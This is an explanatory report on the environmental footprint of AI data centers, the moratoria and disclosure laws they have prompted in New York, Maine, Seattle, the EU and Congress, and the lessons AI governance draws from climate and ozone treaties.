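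Willison's *The AI water issue is fake* quotes Masley's estimate that American data centers accounted for only about 0.2% of the fresh water the country consumed in 2023. About a fifth of that evaporated at the data centers. Local shares can be much larger. In The Dalles, Google used more than a quarter of the town's water in 2021. Masley cites these same data centers to show how far actual use falls below the permitted limit, so a company can stay well within its limit and still be a town's largest water customer.

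Whether a data center's water use does harm depends on the source and the season. A town on a large river may hardly notice it, but an aquifer that refills slowly can drop for years before wells run dry. Evaporative cooling also takes the most water on hot days, when farms and gardens need it, so a town can have a shortage in August that its annual total doesn't show.

Some complaints about water stem from building data centers rather than cooling them. Masley points out that this was true of the story under one of the most influential headlines about data centers and dry taps. To prevent such problems, a regulator would need rules on digging instead of limits on cooling water, though the distinction doesn't help a family whose well has stopped working.

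### What companies do not disclose

Technology companies publish annual emissions reports, but the totals depend on the accounting method. A "location-based" figure uses the actual mix of power plants on the local grid. For a "market-based" figure, a company can subtract clean electricity it has bought elsewhere. Google's market-based carbon figure for a median Gemini request, which uses 0.24 watt-hours, is 0.03 grams. At the average carbon content of American electricity, the request would emit about 0.09 grams.

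A 2024 Guardian analysis found that data centers owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple probably emitted more than seven times the official figure from 2020 to 2022, when measured by location-based emissions, which reflect the local grid's power mix and exclude credit for clean power bought elsewhere. Google reported that its data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 while the emissions from their energy fell by 12%. That fall relied heavily on clean power purchases. Microsoft's total emissions in 2024 were 23% above their 2020 level, largely because of the steel, concrete and chips in new data centers. Buying solar power does not offset the emissions from these materials.

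Other important numbers are missing altogether. Amazon's cloud business, the world's largest, publishes so little about its electricity use that the IEA had to estimate it from the company's water figures. Google, Amazon and Meta design some of their own AI chips and rarely say how many they install or where. Smith and colleagues had to assume that all of these chips go to the United States, though they know Google runs some in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

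Water use at individual sites can be just as hard to find. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's figures from The Oregonian, arguing they were a trade secret. It released them only after a 13-month legal fight.

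## What environmental pressure has changed in law

Environmental campaigners have sought three kinds of rule. The mildest is a disclosure law, which would have spared The Oregonian its legal fight over Google's water use in The Dalles. A stricter kind lets a company build only if it meets certain conditions, such as paying for its own power lines. The strictest is a halt, under which officials stop issuing permits for a time. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest on disclosure, while American states have mostly set conditions. New York is the only state with a halt in force.

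### Disclosure

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It requires them to keep technical documentation for each model, including its energy consumption, which they may estimate from the amount of computing they used if they have not measured it. They must give the documentation to regulators who ask for it, but they don't have to publish it. Openly licensed models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

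The Act's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation. The form covers the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, but for inference it covers only how much computing a benchmark task takes. A regulator could not work out from the completed form how much electricity the model uses once millions of people are sending it requests.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not cover general-purpose models, so their developers must still provide the energy documentation. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

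A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity use, water use, reused heat and share of renewable energy every year. The European Commission collects the reports in a database but publishes only totals. The directive also requires operators to publish their own figures, except for trade secrets, which is how The Dalles described Google's water figures.

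The United States has no comparable federal law. In February 2024, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to have the Environmental Protection Agency study AI's environmental effects and to create a voluntary reporting system, but it died in committee. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to make data centers report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Texas passed a narrower rule that year, requiring large new customers to disclose whether they have requested power for a similar project elsewhere in the state. This should help the grid operator spot duplicate applications, but it doesn't give neighbors information about water use or smoke.

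### Conditions on building

Most of the new conditions concern who pays for electricity. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines for one data center, which uses a tenth of the electricity the utility sells. If all customers share the cost in proportion to their use, the other customers pay $90 million. Regulators can prevent this by putting large data centers in a separate rate class and charging that class for what the utility builds to serve it. In 2025, Oregon passed a law requiring this.

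New Jersey followed in July 2026 with three laws, which Earthjustice praised in a press release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). One sets up a separate process for data center rates, another removes a bonus that utilities earned for belonging to the regional grid, and the third requires state approval for more kinds of transmission line. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills signed a law in April that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs.

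A rule meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills can make pollution worse. If a state tells developers to supply their own power, the quickest way to comply is often to install gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, and people nearby breathe the exhaust. Environmental groups therefore want conditions on the source of the power as well as on who pays for it.

### New York's pause

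On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a data center moratorium, although she had told reporters in May, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium." Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reports that she then made the moratorium a centerpiece of her campaign for reelection, which she won in November.

New York's Executive Order No. 62 pauses state environmental permits for large data centers for up to one year. It covers those that "consume or can consume" at least 50 megawatts, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that projects that already had permits to begin construction can go ahead, and that hospitals, research centers and educational institutions are exempt. During the pause, the Department of Public Service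 is to prepare one statewide environmental study of data centers, and regulators are to finish rules that make data centers supply their own power or pay more for it.

The legislature had passed a broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The law firm Harris Beach Murtha summarizes it in Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, including many smaller projects that the governor's order does not cover.

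The proposal also combines the halt with permanent conditions and disclosure requirements. Data centers that draw 5 megawatts or more at their peak would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources in 2030, two thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Developers of large data centers would have to hold a public hearing at least three months before getting a permit, and tell residents beforehand how much energy and water the project would use and what subsidies they were seeking. Developers would also have to pay for benefits to the host community, such as home energy upgrades.

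The bill's one-year pause begins when the governor signs it. If Hochul signed at the end of December 2026, the pause would last until the end of 2027, more than five months longer than her own order allows. But the bill gives state agencies 18 months to finish their environmental report, so the pause could expire six months before they finish it.

According to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026), Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, which had not yet reached her desk on December 2. Supporters rallied for it that day. In *Gov Hochul* (2026), the climate coalition NY Renews asks supporters to congratulate the governor on her victory and urge her to sign. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told Campbell that it preferred Hochul's order to the bill.

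The order's practical effect is modest so far. The state had four hyperscale data centers in operation and 39 pending applications, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation*. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, about 6% of Virginia's 11,275.

### Maine and Seattle

Maine nearly became the first state to pause construction of large data centers. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have banned new data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027 and set up a council to study them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. In her office's statement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, but she objected that the bill did not exempt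 a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base, and the project's developers promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

Mills cited letters of support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* that emails later obtained by the Bangor Daily News showed the developer had solicited local letters to give her "cover" for the veto. The support may still have been sincere, because a town that has lost its main employer has good reasons to want a new one. But the bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, also disputed the facts, saying that some of the project's permits had been issued for an earlier proposal that was not a data center, and that the developers had not shown how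 little water and energy the data center would use.

The House voted 72 to 65 in favor of overriding the veto, about 20 votes short of the two thirds required (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills created a version of the council by executive order the same day.

The issue returned after the November elections. The owner of the Jay mill applied for state permits on November 9, and the next day the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, objected to making Jay a "testing ground", as Valigra (2026) reported in *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'*. Two legislators who had supported LD 307 then announced a plan to regulate data centers in the session that began on December 2. In *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*, Butts (2026) names Wells, Eliot and Wiscasset among the towns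 that have acted on their own. Mills's council has published draft recommendations for public comment. According to Shepherd (2026) in *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*, they would remove several incentives that developers often seek. As of December 5, Maine had no statewide halt.

Seattle's city council voted unanimously on June 9 for a one-year emergency moratorium on accepting or processing applications for new data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts). Four companies had approached the city's publicly owned utility about five data centers with a combined demand of 369 megawatts, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Each of the roughly 30 existing data centers may still expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes, as GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* explains. If they all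 did, they would add about 600 megawatts, more than the five proposed data centers. That is unlikely, but the moratorium still restricts where growth happens more than it limits the total.

The council expects permanent zoning rules in early 2027, before the moratorium expires in June. The sharpest criticism came from an opinion article in The Seattle Times, *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), which called the vote symbolic politics with real costs.

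The table compares these halts with the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed for the whole country.

| Measure | Data centers covered | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | 50 MW or more | Up to one year | In force until July 2027 at the latest |
| New York legislature's bill | 20 MW or more | One year from signing | Awaiting the governor's decision |
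| Maine's LD 307 | More than 20 MW | Until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| Seattle ordinance | More than 20 MVA | One year | In force until June 2027 |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Any used for AI at scale, and some others above 20 MW | Until Congress ends it | Not passed |

### The Moratorium Act, clause by clause

The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is to stop construction until Congress protects the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Its opening section hardly mentions the environment.

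The bill lists 16 findings, nearly all of them statements by technology executives and scientists. At least six concern lost jobs. One of these is the prediction about entry-level office jobs that the December 2025 letter to Congress left unattributed, which the bill attributes to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Another finding is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". The bill quotes at length from the 2023 pause letter that McKibben supported, and also cites a later call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Only one finding mentions electricity, stating that a data center Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana will use three times as much as New Orleans. No finding mentions water, air pollution or climate change.

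A data center can qualify under the bill in two ways, though news reports often give the threshold simply as 20 megawatts. A data center of any size qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. Otherwise, it qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. Liquid cooling and high power per rack are typical of AI hardware, so a conventional data center that hosts websites could be large and still not be covered.

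The bill would stop construction and upgrading from beginning or continuing. New York's order spares projects that already have their permits, but this bill would stop builders halfway through a job. The limit on upgrading may matter even more, because the definition includes equipment and server racks. A strict regulator could therefore stop a company from putting newer chips into a building it already owns.

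**Conditions for lifting it.** Congress would first have to pass laws with three sets of guarantees:

- The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are "safe and effective" and do not threaten workers' wellbeing, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses.
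- Any data center built afterward does not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It gets no government subsidy and creates union jobs, and the affected communities can approve or reject it.

The environmental movement's influence is much clearer here. Protection of the climate and the environment is an explicit condition, and local consent and the ban on subsidies also featured in the campaign against data centers. But the environmental condition allows no harm at all, and nearly any large building does some. A later Congress would have to decide how much harm to allow, a question the campaign's letters also left open.

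Even laws that met every condition would end the moratorium only if one of them expressly terminated it. But no Congress can bind a later one, so a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on every AI data center. Six of the 11 required items are environmental: water use, energy use, greenhouse gases, wastewater and heat, cooling chemicals, and noise. The report would also include air quality readings from the edge of the site. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect buildings to check the figures. Neighbors would learn far more from these reports than they would under the EU's rules, and Congress could adopt the reporting requirement without stopping any construction.

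The bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, presumably to keep companies from moving their projects abroad. No country, including the United States, has such laws now, so when the bill took effect the ban would cover allies such as Japan and Britain as well as China. It would not stop countries from using chips they design and make themselves.

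Whether such a halt would slow AI development is a separate question. The bill has no chance of becoming law for now, because it lapses when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The federal push to build faster

The White House has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer sites for AI data centers if developers obtained enough new clean power to match their use. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one titled *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

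Trump's order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with other projects worth at least $500 million. It directs federal agencies to look for ways to exempt these projects from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that makes agencies study environmental effects before they approve a project. It also directs agencies to ease air and water rules and make federal land available. The supporting equipment it lists includes gas turbines and coal and nuclear plants but not wind or solar farms. The Energy Department soon chose four of its sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

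An executive order can't cancel a state's moratorium. Most data centers stand on private land, where states issue the air permits and local governments control zoning, so faster federal reviews mainly help with pipelines, power lines and building on wetlands. But local zoning usually doesn't apply on federal land.

In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a law that would override many state laws on AI, but to exempt state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A state that wants to restrict AI may therefore face less federal resistance by regulating data centers rather than AI models.

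### Electricity bills or environmental campaigns?

Rising electricity bills had already convinced many officials that data centers were a political problem, so environmental groups did not need to persuade them. In a Quinnipiac poll of likely New York voters in October, only 2% named data centers as the most important issue in the governor's race, while 22% chose the economy and 19% the cost of living. Hochul paired her moratorium with a promise to lower costs.

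The differences between her order and the legislature's bill are some of the best evidence of what motivated her. Both would make data centers pay more of the cost of their power. Only the bill includes the renewable energy quotas, which would not obviously lower household bills in the short term. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group, which backed the bill, told Inside Climate News that her proposal was "halfway" between the technology industry and her constituents.

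Prices alone don't explain why New York chose a halt. New Jersey also has a Democratic governor and angry electricity customers, and it passed rate laws without stopping construction. One difference is that environmental groups in New York had campaigned for a moratorium for months, backing a bill that Food & Water Watch's organizer described as the group's own idea. In New Jersey, the Sierra Club opposed a moratorium. Two states are too few to prove much, and Hochul was also facing an election. But it seems likely that prices made officials want to act and that campaigners had a proposal for a moratorium ready when they did.

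Environmental groups themselves campaign on prices, which also makes the two causes hard to separate. Four days before Hochul's order, Earthjustice urged her to copy New Jersey and argued mostly from household bills, with climate change as a supporting point. Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, mentioned electricity rates and the environment in the same sentence. Councilmember Debora Juarez had a different motive, saying she would halt AI development entirely if she could.

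The arguments about rates and the environment were not enough in Maine, where Mills accepted both but vetoed the bill to protect one town's jobs. After New York's order, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained that a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". The union-labor condition in the Sanders bill seems intended to answer that complaint, but it would help construction workers only after the halt ended.

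Earlier environmental victories may have mattered as much as the current campaign. Hochul could act without the legislature because large projects in New York need environmental permits, and the statewide study comes under the State Environmental Quality Review Act, as ECOS's *New York governor issues first statewide moratorium on large scale data centers* notes. New York passed that law in 1975. The EU's reporting rules for data centers came out of a climate program that officials were drafting before ChatGPT existed.

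The alliance between people worried about bills and people worried about the environment may not outlast New York's pause. If regulators finish their rules on power costs by July 2027, Hochul will have less reason to extend the pause. Food & Water Watch originally asked for three years, and Mitch Jones, its managing director of policy, still wants a longer moratorium. With the rules in place, he would have to persuade households whose bills were no longer at stake.

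## What AI governance has borrowed from environmental politics

Many of the researchers and diplomats who want international rules for AI study environmental politics because nearly every government has joined agreements on climate change and the ozone layer. They have little interest in how much power or water AI uses. They have copied the climate science panel and the yearly climate conferences. A treaty to limit AI exists only in drafts, which draw at least as heavily on nuclear arms control as on environmental agreements.

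### A climate panel for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Its scientists write long reports, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary line by line. The process typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Government approval gives the summary its political weight. Geden (2025) observes that what governments have agreed on in this way usually goes unchallenged in later climate negotiations. Critics say the search for agreement has made some of the panel's predictions too optimistic.

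In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI. Bengio calls it "inspired by" the IPCC in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Like the IPCC's reports, it makes no policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full version in January 2025, with 96 experts taking part, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The experts could work this fast because Bengio had full editorial control and no government had to approve the text. Governments could comment or dissent, as Ireland's representative did in calling the tone "excessively negative", but none had committed to the findings.

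Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports, a slow one that governments would help write through the United Nations and a fast one by independent scientists. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might lose the political legitimacy that was the main reason to involve the UN. The General Assembly took roughly that risk in August 2025, when it created a panel of 40 experts who report every year without government approval. Developing countries wanted some government guidance, but richer ones opposed any channel for political influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

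Governments voted on the panel's members rather than on the wording of its reports. They approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The panel therefore began without the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

AI is also harder to assess than the climate. The IPCC can rely on peer-reviewed studies because the physics of warming changes little between reports. Companies hold much of the best evidence about AI, and a study may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. The UN panel acknowledged the problem in its July 2026 preliminary report, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

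### Summits without a treaty

The yearly climate conferences, called COPs ("Conference of the Parties"), are meetings of the countries that joined a 1992 climate treaty. They have a permanent secretariat and decide by consensus. The first, in Berlin in 1995, led to the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits for industrialized countries (Perlo 2025, *After Paris*). The United States never ratified it, largely because China did not have to cut its emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included China but let each country choose its own target. Only 57 of the agreement's 194 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

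The AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi copied the rotating hosts and joint declarations of environmental politics, but they have no treaty behind them. Attendance grew from about 100 people at Bletchley to 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. Yet *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series still has an improvised secretariat and that each host sets the agenda. Bletchley was about catastrophic risks, whereas Paris also covered energy use and less common languages, which gave the groups behind *Within Bounds* an opening. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

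The AI summits have an advantage over the COPs in that company leaders attend alongside governments and make their own pledges. An oil company can send lobbyists to a COP, but it cannot become a party to the treaty. In Seoul, AI company leaders agreed to allow safety testing before release, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*.

Perlo wants AI summits to start work on binding agreements now, as governments did on climate before the science was settled. But the Kyoto Protocol was binding, and it failed partly because its negotiators misjudged what the US Senate would accept. A deal on AI would need fewer countries, since the United States and China control most of the leading models. But both treat AI as a matter of national security, and Perlo notes that their dispute over China's status in the climate talks never involved the same cutthroat rivalry.

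### The ozone treaty as a model

AI treaty writers find more encouragement in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Two years earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to cuts. The protocol started with partial cuts and let its members tighten them without negotiating a new treaty. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and, later, money to help them do it, and every country eventually joined.

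*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to halt advanced AI development outside a single international body, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent because it moved the world from CFCs to safer gases called HFCs. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), includes a trade rule much like Montreal's. Only member countries could buy AI chips and the machines that make them. The commentary on *Article VI* recommends stricter rules for the machines, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave, whereas chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. The rule might be easier to enforce for chips than it was for CFCs, because many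 chemical companies could make CFCs, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

The treaty's backers would also go much further than the Montreal Protocol did. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes a version that would let states use cyberattacks and military force against facilities developing superintelligence if milder measures failed.

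Finke instead borrows from the Vienna Convention, but reverses its order of research first and limits later. Governments could follow that order because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. AI improves much faster, so Finke would impose limits immediately and give a new organization five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, compared with a year under the Paris Agreement. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data center has taken.

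The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. First, CFC makers could sell the replacements, and DuPont, the largest, came to support limits before the protocol was signed. A company that gave up superhuman AI would have no obvious replacement to sell, though specialized AI might serve for some purposes, and the draft treaty allows exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars. Second, scientists can detect cheating on CFCs by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Inspectors would probably have to locate the chips to find a secret training run.

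### Capping compute

Under an emissions cap such as the European Union's, regulators set a total for a group of industries, issue allowances that add up to it, and let companies trade them. Trading works because carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it.

Proposals to cap compute also limit an input that officials can count, although they rarely mention emissions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes an international organization to enforce and update the thresholds. Yudkowsky and Soares's website suggests thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Anyone could use up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to report the training in advance and submit to monitoring. Training runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Outside estimates put OpenAI's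 GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the limit.

The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Those 16 chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time they would need to reach the legal limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or two years at full speed. Somebody with a smaller, unmonitored group would need even longer, so the two rules fit together reasonably well.

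An emissions cap limits total emissions, but the AI cap limits the size of each training run. Trading allowances would defeat the AI cap's purpose, because the company that wanted to train the largest model would buy everyone else's.

The effect of a unit of computing also changes over time. A tonne of carbon dioxide will trap as much heat in 2030 as it does today, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing. Finke points out that even a cap below what companies now use would therefore not stop progress. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, then after three years a run at the legal limit would match one 27 times larger today, which is more than GPT-4 used. The draft treaty tries to address this by also restricting research, and by letting the head of its agency change the limits for 30 days before a council has to approve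 them.

### Few builders, little time and no agreed measure

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's newsletter post, suggests that AI may be more manageable than climate change, which involves billions of emitters, because only a handful of leading laboratories and a dozen or two states matter. That advantage may not last. The post quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research center, who say that controlling what people build gets harder as the number of developers grows. They also want society to prepare for the effects. In climate policy this is called adaptation, and campaigners long treated it as surrender. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he later changed his mind.

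Climate negotiators also have a shared measure of the problem, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. It was about 280 parts per million before industrialization and is more than 420 now, and any country can check this for itself. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI system is, so it is hard to say when a limit on AI has achieved its purpose. Finke compares several possible tests and finds that the ones easiest to verify, such as a fixed end date, can reveal little about whether AI has become safe to develop. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, but experts would have to judge it, and governments might not accept their judgment.

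A shared number can also cause problems. The campaigner recalls that many people came to see 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, though scientists had never described it that way. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The post predicts a similar problem with artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) if safety advocates keep arguing over when it will arrive. Negotiators would still need a threshold in any treaty, even an arbitrary one.

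### What earlier movements achieved

People who want to slow AI often face the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) with a list of technologies that people had restrained, including nuclear power and genetically modified food.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified products from late 1998 to 2004, after protests and supermarket boycotts. Farmers elsewhere kept planting modified crops, which now cover roughly 200 million hectares, and European livestock eat imported modified soy. A similar refusal to train advanced AI in Europe would probably leave most of the world's AI development unaffected.

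Protest slowed nuclear power, but American orders for reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mainly because of rising costs and weaker demand. Opponents of an AI pause can also point to the fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from these fuels.

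Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* draws the more hopeful lesson that governments act on great dangers when mass movements force them to. Wilson credits disarmament campaigners with the nuclear test ban of 1963, and groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future with making the Paris Agreement possible. The Paris example can't be right as stated, because both groups began in 2018, three years after governments adopted the agreement. The test ban is a better case, although it also followed the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened the leaders who signed it.

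Some AI safety advocates hope that a frightening accident will produce strict rules. The climate campaigner doubts it, because floods and heat waves have rarely led to action on the scale of the problem. The post cites a hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Many people took it as a warning, but others then described it as a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and news coverage turned to other subjects. In the campaigner's view, a crisis changes policy only if a movement already exists to keep up the pressure.

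### The danger of becoming partisan

Both parties once supported American environmental law. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, signed a major clean air law in 1990. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argued in 2024 that environmentalism now divides Americans by party much more than it divides people in other countries, and that this was not inevitable. AI safety advocates who ally with one party may likewise gain quick support but leave every law vulnerable to the next election. AI does not yet divide American voters by party nearly as much as climate change does.

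The history of climate policy only partly supports this warning. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, so both parties backed the position that kept the United States from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate spending law in American history, passed without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025. Support from one party was enough to pass the law but not to keep it in place, and a limit on AI would have to last much longer than three years to be useful.

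### Are AI companies like oil companies?

Environmentalists rarely socialize with oil executives, but AI safety researchers often have friends at AI companies and sometimes take jobs there. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* explains this by dividing environmentalists into three groups. Some want less economic activity, others want abundant energy from sources such as wind or nuclear power, and the third group accepts fossil fuels but tries to make them cleaner. The post likens AI safety researchers to the third group, because most of them share the companies' belief that advanced AI is the best route to a wonderful future. It calls for more people like the second group, who would pursue cures or cheap energy directly without assuming that anyone has to build general AI first.

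A reader objected that the post misrepresents degrowth, arguing that its supporters think carefully about the effects of shrinking an economy. The comparison also fits less well now that many safety researchers want to halt the most advanced AI, which is different from making it cleaner.

Campaigners use the oil comparison more bluntly, to accuse AI companies of knowingly endangering the public for profit. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming since the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on it. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. That makes it harder to accuse them of hiding the danger, though it hardly excuses them for adding to it.

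The climate campaigner also objects that the case for restraint is much harder to make against AI, because nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates what people have claimed for fossil fuels. Alex Epstein's *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* (2014) credits them with longer lives and better medicine, and oil companies still argue that poor countries need them to develop. But much of the benefit of fossil fuels is the energy they provide, which wind and solar can also supply, and climate campaigners made far more headway once those became cheap.

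## Where environmental and AI safety campaigners join and part

People who draft AI treaties can borrow from the Montreal Protocol without working with environmentalists, but protest organizers have less choice. Since early 2026, people who fear that AI could cause human extinction and people who object to data centers have attended the same marches. The two groups often disagree about what is wrong with AI, and they have argued about it for several years.

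### The quarrel over distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) rejected the letter, supporting a few of its proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but calling the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". In the group's view, talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame machines for what companies do. They traced such talk to longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is one of the most important moral tasks, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI already does. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper,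 said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The debate over the pause letter hardly touched on the environment. Gebru and colleagues listed exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and concentrated power as the harms the letter had ignored, but not emissions or water. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, did mention climate change, arguing that existing AI could already worsen it and other dangers such as nuclear war. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeated her complaint that less dramatic risks did not get "Hollywood-level attention". McKibben sided with the safety campaigners that May by signing the one-sentence statement on extinction, which Goudarzi (2023) reported had more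 than 350 initial signers.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organized the statement, replied that societies can manage several risks at once and that ignoring either kind would be reckless. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later found some support for this in an experiment, in which reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms. But the experiment only measured readers' worries. Campaigners also compete for grants and legislators' time, where a gain for one cause could more easily be a loss for another.

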